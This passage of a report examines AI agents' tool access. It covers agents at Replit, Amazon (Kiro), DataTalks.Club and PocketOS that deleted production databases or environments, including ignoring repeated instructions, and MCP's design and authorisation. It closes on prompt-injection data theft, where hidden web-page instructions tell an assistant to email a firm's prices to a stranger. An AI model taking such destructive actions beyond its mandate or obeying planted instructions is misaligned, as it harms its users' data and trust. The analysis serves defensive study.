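Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and make it easier to restore earlier versions. It would also give the agent access to the company's documentation and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that, under the new setup, new apps started with a clean production database while changes went to the development one.

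Separating the databases matters most for the access argument. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now create and alter tables in the development database, but it can read production data only through a read-only copy. Even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or ignores repeated ones, it cannot directly delete the live records. It can still read them, however, so the change protects the data much more against destruction than against leaks.

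The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent had removed a column of customers' phone numbers from the development database, publishing would remove the real numbers too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. The user still has to catch the error, but only when publishing instead of during every command.

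Some copied apps kept sharing a database with the app they came from until Replit shut down those shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's data disappeared.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon, a larger and more experienced organisation, had a similar accident in December 2025. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, described a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

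Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Decoder places the interruption in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that the earlier outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the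 claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It is unclear from this explanation whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the authorisation requests.

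If a badly configured role caused the outage, as Amazon says, a well configured one would have prevented it, whatever Kiro tried to do. To that extent, Amazon's defence supports the claim that restricting access limits harm. Engineers can also fix a role's configuration without understanding why the model ran the deletion.

The reply does much less to support the prediction that institutions will grant access carefully. AWS sells access controls to other companies, yet it misconfigured its own. The phrase "broader than expected" also implies that the people responsible did not know what they had granted. A small firm that connects an agent to its accounts in an afternoon is unlikely to do better than AWS.

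Gizmodo raised a different objection, that although a person could have made the same error, an agent did. This has some force, because organisations often give engineers more access than they need, assuming they will hesitate or ask a colleague before deleting a system that customers use. That assumption may not hold for an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions. Still, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and the published accounts give no error rates that would settle the matter.

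Amazon responded with safeguards including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review adds a second person's check, but it does not by itself limit what a tool can do once that person has agreed. In March 2026 Amazon faced similar questions after a series of outages on its shopping website and app. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Amazon again said that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

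### Accidents without a hostile aim

The published accounts give no sign that Replit's agent or Kiro was trying to do harm, or that an attacker had misled either one. Kiro seems to have been trying to solve the problem its users gave it. Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff contains similar cases. Claude deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model takes initiative the user didn't intend. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

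Such accidents continued in 2026. petermccannstrain's *Tools Give Models Hands* describes one at DataTalks.Club, a community for data engineers. In February Alexey Grigorev, who runs the community, was using Claude Code to reorganise its servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a written description. The record Terraform keeps of existing systems was missing. The agent ran the command that destroys everything Terraform manages, which deleted a database with almost two million rows. Amazon's support staff found a usable backup, and the data was back within about a day.

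In April an agent working for PocketOS, a small company, deleted the company's production database through Railway, a hosting service. The agent used a token that worked across the company's whole account and did not expire quickly. Railway delayed deletions elsewhere in its product so that customers could reverse them, but had not yet added the delay to the command the agent used.

Narrower permissions would have prevented most of these losses. Replit's agent did not need permission to delete live records, and Kiro could have worked under a role that allowed repairs but not the deletion of a whole environment. A token limited to one task would probably have saved PocketOS's database. Grigorev's case is harder because the job was to change live infrastructure, which may have required removing some of it. For that case, petermccannstrain recommends using a short-lived credential limited to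 the systems being moved and having a person approve Terraform's plan before it runs.

The same essay acknowledges that narrow credentials move some of the risk to the system that issues them, which needs broad authority and is therefore an attractive target. It argues that a company can watch one such system more easily than a hundred configuration files containing powerful tokens. It also acknowledges that a handful of incidents is not a full count. Nobody has published an industry-wide figure for such losses, so these cases show how the accidents happen but not how often.

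## The Model Context Protocol: a common way to connect models to tools

A browser or a command line gives an agent access to a whole environment. Connecting the agent to individual services, as with the calendar tools, can give it much less access, but before 2025 a programmer usually had to build each new connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, removed most of that work.

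### Fifty connectors or fifteen implementations

Suppose five AI applications, including a chat assistant and a coding agent, need to reach the same ten services, such as a calendar, a code host and a customer database. Without a shared standard, developers have to write a connector for each pairing of application and service, 50 in total, and repair them whenever an application or a service changes. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it created the protocol because every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

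With a shared standard, the maker of each application or service implements it once, so five applications and ten services need 15 implementations. Adding a sixth application takes one more implementation instead of ten more connectors. The official Model Context Protocol specification credits some of the idea to the Language Server Protocol, an earlier standard that let many code editors support many programming languages in the same way.

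Needing fewer connectors also widens agents' access. All 50 pairings are still possible, and a user can often create one by adding a few lines to an application's settings. Before the protocol, many pairings never existed because nobody thought the connector was worth writing. This limited what agents could reach, though nobody intended it as a security measure.

### Moving the meeting through MCP

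The protocol divides the work among a host, its clients and one or more servers. The host is the AI application. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to any application that supports the protocol. For each server, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages only with that server. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, the host is responsible for permissions and consent and keeps the full conversation, so a calendar server, for example, should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see the user's other servers.

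The table shows, in simplified form, the messages that would move Thursday's meeting with Dana under the protocol's November 2025 version. It leaves out the check that Friday afternoon is free.

| Sender | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Client | `initialize` | The protocol version, the application's name and the features it supports |
| Server | Reply | The version it will use, and the fact that it offers tools |
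| Client | `initialized` | Confirmation that the connection is ready |
| Client | `tools/list` | A request for the server's tools |
| Server | Reply | `list_events` and `move_event`, each with a description and an input schema |
| Client | `tools/call` | `list_events`, for Thursday |
| Server | Reply | "Meeting with Dana, 10:00, event ev_482" |
| Client | `tools/call` | `move_event`, for ev_482, to Friday at 14:00 |
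| Server | Reply | "ev_482 now starts on Friday at 14:00" |

The first three messages are the handshake, in which the two programs agree on a version and exchange lists of features. The server then describes its tools, giving each one an input schema, which is a formal statement of what the tool accepts. The schema for `move_event` requires an event's identifier and a new start time, and the server can reject a call that lacks either.

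The model has no part in the exchange until the tool list arrives. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a method for assessing the risks of MCP servers, describes how the host then puts the tools' names and descriptions into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes anything. The model compares the user's request with those descriptions and chooses a tool. It never sees the code behind the tool, so it relies on the server author's description even if that description is wrong, which an attacker can exploit.

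Having chosen, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, as in any agent loop. The host can show a permission prompt at this point. If the call goes ahead, the client wraps it in a standard message:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 4, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_event",
            "arguments": {"event_id": "ev_482",
                          "new_start": "2025-11-14T14:00"}}}
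```

The format is JSON-RPC, an older convention for having one program run a function in another. The server translates the message into a request the calendar service accepts, then returns the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context and runs the model again. The message doesn't identify the model that chose the tool, so the same server works with any company's model.

The July 28, 2026 version removed the handshake. Remote servers had issued a session number during the handshake, and every later message had to return to the same machine or one that shared its records. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, each request now carries the protocol version and the application's details, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can still ask what features a server has first, but doesn't have to.

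### What a server offers, and where it runs

Tools are one of three things a server can offer. Resources are data for the user or the model to read, and prompts are ready-made messages or workflows for the user to start. A calendar server might offer this week's schedule as a resource and "plan my week" as a prompt. Tools matter most for the access argument because the model itself chooses to call them and some of them change things.

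A server can also request input from the user during a call, which the specification calls elicitation. For example, a server about to delete three files can have the host display a question first. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. Since July 2026, a server may make such a request only while it is handling a call from the client, so that every question relates to a call.

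Servers run either on the user's computer or on a provider's machines. The host starts a local server as an ordinary program, using a command from a settings file. Unless something confines it, the server can do whatever the user's account can do, so installing one requires as much trust as installing any other software. The specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". The client reaches a remote server over the web. A remote server can't open files on the user's computer, but it needs some proof that the user has allowed the connection.

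### How authorisation changed from version to version

The protocol's first version had no rules for that proof. Its maintainers added them in March 2025 and have revised them in every version since.

| Version | Authorisation and identity | Long-running tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework for authorisation | No dedicated support |
| March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 | No dedicated support |
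| June 2025 | A separate authorisation server handles logins; each token is tied to one MCP server | No dedicated support |
| November 2025 | An application can identify itself by a web address, without registering first | Experimental "tasks" |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on where an approval came from; the older method of automatic registration is on its way out | Tasks redesigned as an optional extension |

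The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March lists an authorization framework based on OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. The user logs in with the service and approves a request. The application then receives a token, a temporary key with limited powers, but never the password.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows one such request from start to finish. In the calendar example, the client would first contact the server without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the client to the authorisation server it trusts. The client identifies itself there, and the user logs in and approves a scope, a named set of permissions such as reading events. The client then attaches the resulting token to every message. When the model first tries to move a meeting, the server rejects the request because the token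 covers only reading. Its response specifies the scope required, which the client must then request.

This comes close to the principle of least privilege, which the access argument depends on. An agent can start with read-only access and gain permission to make changes only when a task requires it, with a record of each increase.

The June 2025 revision fixed two weaknesses in the first framework. MCP servers previously had to handle logins and issue tokens themselves, according to Parecki (2025), a specialist in login standards who contributed to the change. Even the developer of a small calendar server had to get a login system right. The revision moved these tasks to a separate authorisation server. It also required clients to name the server a token was for. Without that requirement, as Dissanayaka explains, a malicious server that received a user's token could present it to another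 server that trusted the same login provider, which would accept it if it didn't check which server the token was for. Dissanayaka considers this the most common attack on MCP systems in real use.

In November 2025 the maintainers added a way for applications to identify themselves to services they had never contacted before. An application can give a web address as its identity, and the authorisation server looks up the description there. This establishes which application is asking, but not whether it should be given access. The July 2026 version requires the client to check that an approval came from the authorisation server it had contacted, whenever the response identifies its sender. The risk of confusing one server with another is greater in MCP than in most uses of OAuth because one client often deals with many servers.

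Amazon Web Services contributed the Tasks extension, which handles jobs that take too long for a single reply, such as exporting five years of appointments. The server responds with a reference number, which the client uses to check progress, send further input or cancel the job. The redesign removed the command that listed a client's tasks, because without sessions a server could not safely tell whose tasks to list. A host that loses a reference number may therefore have trouble finding the job it started.

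The consultancy IntuitionLabs notes that the protocol's authorisation framework is optional and applies to remote servers. A local server commonly uses a token stored on the computer, and the protocol does not prevent that token from giving access to a whole account, as the token used to destroy PocketOS's database did.

Scopes are also only as narrow as the service makes them. If a calendar offers a single scope for reading and writing everything, the client can't request less. Under the Model Context Protocol authorisation rules, clients should request only the scopes they need. But if the server refuses a request without naming a scope, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, so a server author who publishes a long one will receive broad requests by default.

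The user approves a scope once, and the agent may use it "possibly hundreds of calls later", in Dissanayaka's words, for purposes the user never imagined. A valid token shows only that somebody allowed this kind of action, so the host has to judge whether they would want this particular one.

### Adoption by Anthropic's competitors

The protocol needed support from companies other than Anthropic to save much work. TechCrunch reported OpenAI's adoption on March 25, 2025, and Google's plans to follow on April 9, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* also lists Microsoft among the companies that integrated it within months, and the software vendor Agnost AI reports that Microsoft built it into Windows 11.

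In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after the core of the Linux operating system and other shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public servers at the time, and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products supporting the protocol.

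The same maintainers kept making the decisions after the transfer, and by 2026 they included an OpenAI employee. But the transfer does make it harder for any one company to close the standard or change it to favor its own products. In November 2026 the maintainers committed to two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

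Programmers usually build servers and clients with ready-made code libraries. Monthly downloads of these libraries rose from 97 million in December 2025 to more than 400 million by July 2026, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes as a fourfold increase within the year. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Honeycomb, which makes software that helps engineers investigate faults, provides a better sign of use. Its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, reports in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

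### Why the server counts differ

The official registry, a public index of servers, opened as a preview in September 2025 and held nearly 2,000 entries that November. The latest official count, from August 2026, was 21,643, nearly eleven times as many. It comes from *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security study based on a download of the whole index.

Other directories have very different totals. In November 2025, when the official registry had 2,000 servers, the PulseMCP directory listed more than 6,490. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers servers collected from 17 marketplaces, including Tencent's, which listed 1,088, and Baidu's, which listed 45,340.

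Much of the difference comes from how servers get onto a list. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the official registry invites maintainers to add their own servers, so any server whose maintainer hasn't done so is missing. It also lets anyone build a compatible registry on top, so the same server can appear in several directories and be counted more than once if their totals are added together. Even within the official registry, the total depends on whether one counts servers or versions, because its 21,643 servers account for 72,606 version records.

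Some listed servers no longer work. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote addresses from the official registry and Smithery, a large commercial directory, and 76 of them (42.5%) accepted a connection within five seconds. That share is a rough guide at best, because the Smithery sample had equal numbers of popular, middling and obscure servers, which doesn't match the directory's mix. The study also found only 29 remote addresses in the official registry, whereas *Same Name, Different Server* found that 35.9% of its version records declared one.

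Public lists of MCP servers omit private ones. A bank that builds a server for its own customer records has no reason to list it, and outsiders cannot count it. Private servers may have the most sensitive access, so a total taken from public lists is a poor measure of how much agents can reach.

The registry's format also has no place for definitions of individual tools, so none of the 72,606 records includes one. Someone deciding whether to install a calendar server can read a general description of it in the registry, but has to connect to the server or read its code to learn whether it can delete events as well as move them.

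### What the protocol leaves to the host and the user

The MCP specification requires hosts to get the user's explicit agreement before invoking any tool, and states that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. However, it also states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". MCP standardises how a program requests access and how a service authorises it, but the host's maker decides whether a permission prompt appears, and the user decides what to connect and approve.

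Since March 2025, servers have been able to use tool annotations to label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside a closed system. A host could approve read-only tools automatically and ask the user about the rest. But a malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, the protocol's co-creator, questioned what use a host could make of labels it couldn't trust.

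The maintainers settled on treating every label as a hint. Hosts must not rely on a label unless they trust the server, and should assume that an unlabelled tool can make changes, including destructive ones, and reach the outside world. But according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, many servers come without labels, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply this cautious default. Most hosts trust a server simply because a user installed it. No host let users filter tools by label. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

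The same post argues that labels on individual tools miss the risk from combining them, because users routinely connect several servers in one session. Suppose a user connects a dozen servers with five tools each. If ten of those tools read private material and six can send something out, there are 60 ways to pair a reader with a sender, and no server's documentation mentions the pairs that involve another server's tools.

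Only the host can check for such pairs, because only it can see every connected server. The protocol deliberately stops servers from seeing one another, which protects the user's data from servers that might snoop on it but also means that the calendar server can't refuse requests when a risky server is connected. The host could, for example, block outgoing messages once an agent has read something from an untrusted source, and several proposals in 2026 would add labels to help with this. The post still recommends network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee.

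### Easier to revoke and easier to grant

Supporters of the standard can point to controls that a browser agent lacks. Unlike a click, an MCP call names the tool. Since July 2026 the name also appears in the header of each web request, where a company's network equipment can read it without reading the rest of the message. A firm could log every use of `move_event`, or block `delete_event` for everyone. If each server has its own token, an administrator can also revoke the agent's access to the calendar without affecting its other connections.

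This depends on people knowing which connections exist. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no single enforced way for an application to declare its servers. One chat application it examined lists them in its own settings file. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, writes that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, programmers at many companies connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before the staff who run the company's shared systems could ask about it. McLuckie doesn't think the programmers were reckless, and presents the July 2026 version of MCP as the remedy because it lets those staff manage MCP like other web traffic.

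The opposing worry is that easy connections make broad access normal. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a feature for large organisations, supports both sides. It lets a company decide centrally which servers each group of employees may use, through the same system that handles their logins. Security staff can set the policy in one place and have one record of what it allowed. Previously, each employee approved each server separately, and nobody could see all the access that had been granted. The feature therefore better meets the condition that people know what they have granted.

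It also removes the approvals, so an employee who logs in for the first time finds every permitted server already connected and sees no consent screens. The Model Context Protocol blog presents this as a benefit, on the grounds that the old "per-user authorization tax keeps most of them switched off". If that is right, inconvenience had been limiting access, as the work of writing connectors did before 2024, and the new feature removes that limit too.

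A careful administrator can replace it with a better one, and a company with competent security staff may well end up safer than it was when programmers connected whatever they liked. Individual users have no administrator, and for them the standard has mostly made it easier to add access. Even in a well-run company, though, the policy sets access by the employee's role rather than by the task. Amazon's staff said that before the Kiro outage they similarly gave AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. An agent asked to move one meeting could also reach the design files and the customer database, because its user can.

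## What 177,436 published tools let agents do

Stein's study, published in March 2026, sorted 177,436 MCP tools by whether they change anything and how open an environment they work in, then used download figures to estimate which kinds people install. The number of MCP servers gives little indication of what agents can do with them.

### How Stein collected the tools

Stein collected 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and adding servers from the Smithery directory and two popular lists. Stein then removed duplicates and any server that no GitHub user had starred (a star works much like a bookmark). Next, Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and dropped servers whose documentation didn't clearly define their tools. That left 19,388 servers with about nine tools each.

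Claude then classified the tools from their names and descriptions. Nobody ran the tools or audited their code, so the labels are only as accurate as the developers' descriptions.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads between November 2024 and February 2026 on NPM and PyPI, the standard public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download data. These servers contained 42,498 tools and were downloaded 78 million times.

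### What a tool does and where it works

Besides action tools, the study counts perception tools, which gather information, and reasoning tools, which process it. It describes narrow tools as working in constrained environments and general-purpose tools in unconstrained ones. The table gives a narrow and a general-purpose example of each type.

| | Constrained environment | Unconstrained environment |
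|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read the balance of a linked bank account | Read any file on a computer |
| Reasoning | Estimate the fee for a payment on one blockchain | Plan the steps of a job for an agent that controls a browser |
| Action | Move an event in a calendar | Run any command on a computer |

Most servers mix tools that read with tools that act, so Claude judged each tool's impact separately. It judged the environment once per server and gave all of that server's tools the same label. A tool for reading files therefore counts as general-purpose if its server can read any folder on the computer.

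"Constrained" describes where a tool works, and a constrained tool can still do a lot of damage. One of the worked examples Stein gave Claude was a server for Base, a blockchain network, labeled constrained because it offers a fixed set of operations on one network. One of those operations sends cryptocurrency from the user's wallet without outside approval, so an agent that made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions could presumably empty the wallet.

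### From reading to acting

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of published tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools made up 27% of downloads at the start of the 16-month study and 65% at the end. A shorter summary of the study gives the starting figure as 24%. The early shares are less reliable than the later ones because there were so few downloads that a handful of servers could change the percentages substantially.

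The shift was larger among official servers, those published by registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub, where action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads. Official servers offer less than 5% of the tools in the study but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so hobbyists' experiments don't explain the trend.

At first, much of the growth in action tools came from tools that work with one piece of software. Later, most of it came from tools that control a browser, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, or a whole computer. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period.

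Tools that read and tools that act also tend to work in different environments. About 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments, such as a single database, while 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that could act. Stein concludes that potentially consequential actions increasingly take place in the least controlled environments.

### Why tool counts and downloads differ

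Action tools and general-purpose tools are both much more common among downloads than among published tools.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| | | |
| Constrained environment | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| Unconstrained environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Most published tools read things, and most work within one service, but that doesn't mean agents mostly do the same. The count of tools largely reflects how many different services developers have written connectors for. A connector for one brand of accounting software is useful only to people who have that software, while a browser server works with almost any website, so a few browser servers can attract a very large number of users.

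General-purpose servers also need fewer tools, because a server that can run any command doesn't need separate tools for renaming and deleting files. General-purpose servers made up about 21% of servers throughout the period but held only 14% of the tools, or roughly six each, compared with ten for a narrow server.

Downloads are concentrated in very few servers. The 13 most popular servers on NPM, the top 1%, accounted for 79% of its downloads, and the top 1% on PyPI accounted for 43%. The download shares mostly describe a couple of dozen popular servers, but they are still a better guide to agents' access than counts of published tools, since a tool that nobody has installed gives agents no access.

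However, download counts can't show which tools people use. NPM and PyPI count downloads of a whole server, so Stein treats each download as a single use of every tool on it. Suppose someone installs a file server so that an agent can read their notes. If the server can also edit and delete files, the download adds to the total for action tools even if the agent never changes anything. The 65% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents act. It is a better measure of the access agents are given, because the agent gets the editing tools unless the user or the host application blocks them.

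### Software work and payments

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service account for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Stein estimated how much is at stake when agents act by matching each tool to an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. O*NET surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Some tools are for managing medication, filing taxes or navigating drones, but tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

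These ratings describe occupations, not individual actions, so they can understate how dangerous a tool is. The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS were doing technical work that the study would probably rate as medium-stakes.

Finance is the main exception to Stein's overall pattern. Several high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the pattern predicts, although it explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

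That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as everything else. The increase still matters because an agent with a payment tool can lose money directly.

### Servers built with AI help

AI agents increasingly help build the tools that agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026. Claude was the main assistant in about 69% of the servers with such signs.

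The signs of AI assistance come from each project's public GitHub history in its first 30 days. Any one sign is enough to count a project as AI-assisted. The signs include a line crediting an AI tool as co-author, a settings file for a coding agent, a contribution from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool in a developer's notes. But a settings file shows only that somebody set up a coding agent for the project, and the agent may have written one line of the server or all of it.

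The method also misses a lot of AI use, because a developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no sign of it in the project's history. As a check, Stein ran the documentation of 197 projects through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 85, and the project histories showed AI involvement in only 24 of those. Some developers may have written the code themselves and used a chatbot only for the documentation, but the result suggests that the true share of AI-assisted servers is higher than the study's figure.

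However, the rise from 6% to 62% probably overstates how quickly developers took up AI help. In January 2025, Anthropic had not yet released Claude Code, and many programmers who used AI were copying code from chat windows. Coding agents often credit themselves automatically, so some of the increase must come from developers who already used AI switching to tools that leave a record.

Stein infers that a shortage of human programmers no longer limits the supply of tools, which seems right. The work of writing connectors, which MCP had already reduced, therefore limits agents' access even less.

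In the ordinary case, a person asked for the server and published it, and other people decided whether to install it, so the figures don't show agents widening their own access. An agent could also write a tool for itself during a task, as a coding agent with a command line does whenever it writes a script. The script runs with the passwords, files and network connection the agent already has, so it helps the agent use its access better but doesn't add to it. An agent would gain new access only by finding credentials that nobody had meant to give it or by breaking out of its restrictions, and a count of published servers wouldn't show either.

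### How reliable the figures are

The download figures count installations, and one installation may lead to thousands of tool calls or none. Repeated downloads by automated systems inflate the count, as they do for MCP's code libraries, while companies that keep their own copies of a server reduce it. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones organisations rely on.

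The dataset omits some of the most common ways of giving an agent access. Someone who connects a calendar to Claude's chat application from a menu, for example, downloads nothing from NPM or PyPI. These ready-made connectors are mostly narrow, so omitting them probably makes the general-purpose share look too high. The command line in Claude Code and the browser in ChatGPT Atlas are also missing because they are built into those products, and their absence makes the share look too low. Without figures for both groups, there is no way to tell which error is larger.

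Smithery's data offers a partial check on the download figures, because it counts uses of the servers people reach through Smithery, including some that run remotely. IT tools made up about 80% of those uses between January and August 2025, compared with 90% of NPM and PyPI downloads. The download data therefore leans towards programmers, but software work makes up most of the activity on both measures.

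Stein also tested Claude's labels against those of 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, who each labelled 100 servers or tools without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7, which is good. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server's environment was constrained, but kappa was only 0.3, which researchers usually call fair.

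The 72% agreement rate is only slightly higher than chance would produce, since two people who each labelled 79% of servers "constrained" at random would agree on about two-thirds of them. The finding that action tools now dominate is therefore much more secure than the rise in general-purpose servers from 41% to 50%. Because a few servers account for most downloads, misclassifying one popular server could noticeably change the result. But the most popular servers are also the easiest to check by hand, and Playwright, for example, clearly gives agents access to the whole web.

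### What the figures mean for narrow access

The access argument depends on each grant being narrow, but by early 2026 about half of downloads were for servers that open an unconstrained environment. Some of the people who installed them will have narrowed the agent's access with a sandbox or a list of approved websites, which the download figures don't record. The remaining downloads included servers like the one for Base, which don't give narrow access either. To be narrow, a grant for making payments would also need a spending limit and preferably a list of approved recipients.

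The growth of general-purpose tools also makes permissions harder to manage. A user can tell Claude Code to always allow a tool that reads calendar events and always block one that transfers cryptocurrency. A browser tool is harder to judge in advance because it can download either a file the user needs or malware. The user then has to review individual uses, which Stein expects to become arduous. The study suggests that future systems could take the context of each use into account, and that developers or regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers and other consequential actions.

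General-purpose tools also make monitoring harder. Downloads of a tax-filing server give outsiders some idea of what agents are doing, but an agent could use a browser tool for almost anything. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are written workflows for doing a particular job with general-purpose tools. This would still miss tools that agents write for themselves as needed and never publish.

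### An early signal for UK financial authorities

Monitoring public tools can still give regulators early notice of what agents may soon be able to do. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April. Coinbase's website announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year. Surveys of financial firms had not yet recorded such wallets when Stein compared the methods. Anyone watching GitHub would have known several months early that the tool existed, but not whether any bank was using it.

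The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Stein works, had already tried the method on finance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on 27,899 listings and sorted more than 1,000 finance-focused servers into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers fell into the top two levels, which cover tools that can carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. This trend is better evidence for concern about finance than the total number of payment servers, because it shows a change in what new financial tools could do. However, AISI did not verify the publishers' descriptions of their servers.

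Stein's study was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which is responsible for the stability of the UK's financial system. *The BoE's approach to innovation in AI, DLT, quantum computing* (2025) reports that the Bank worked with the institute on AI agents that year and was expanding its monitoring of AI adoption to catch emerging risks. Public tool data is useful in the early stages of that monitoring because it is free, regularly updated and easy to process automatically. A regulator can use it to decide which firms or products to ask about, but still needs surveys, interviews and usage records to find out what regulated firms are doing.

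The Bank's other evidence suggests that the tools were available well before the financial system relied on them. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable for such work. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that institutions will hold back access until a system has proved reliable.

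The committee nevertheless expected the risks to grow. It worried that firms might ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements, when deciding whether to use agents. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to examine agents in payments and financial markets. The published discussion doesn't mention the tool data, so it is unclear how much the data influenced that request.

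Payments were at a similar stage three months later. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people still making the payments themselves (Breeden, 2026). Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the payments too. Breeden thought existing rules might not be enough once that happened, because relying on a person to check everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic".

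## Data theft through connected tools: EchoLeak and the GitHub server

Stein's study classified tools one at a time, but an agent usually has several, and a combination can allow actions that no single tool allows. In 2025 security researchers showed this with two widely used products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server. In both cases an outsider could have stolen private data by writing a message and waiting for an agent to read it.

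### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to content the attacker could have written, and can send data out.

Suppose the owner of a building firm has an AI assistant with up to three tools, for reading the firm's contracts, opening web pages and sending email. The owner asks it to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to send the firm's prices to a stranger.

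| Reads contracts | Opens web pages | Sends email | What could happen |
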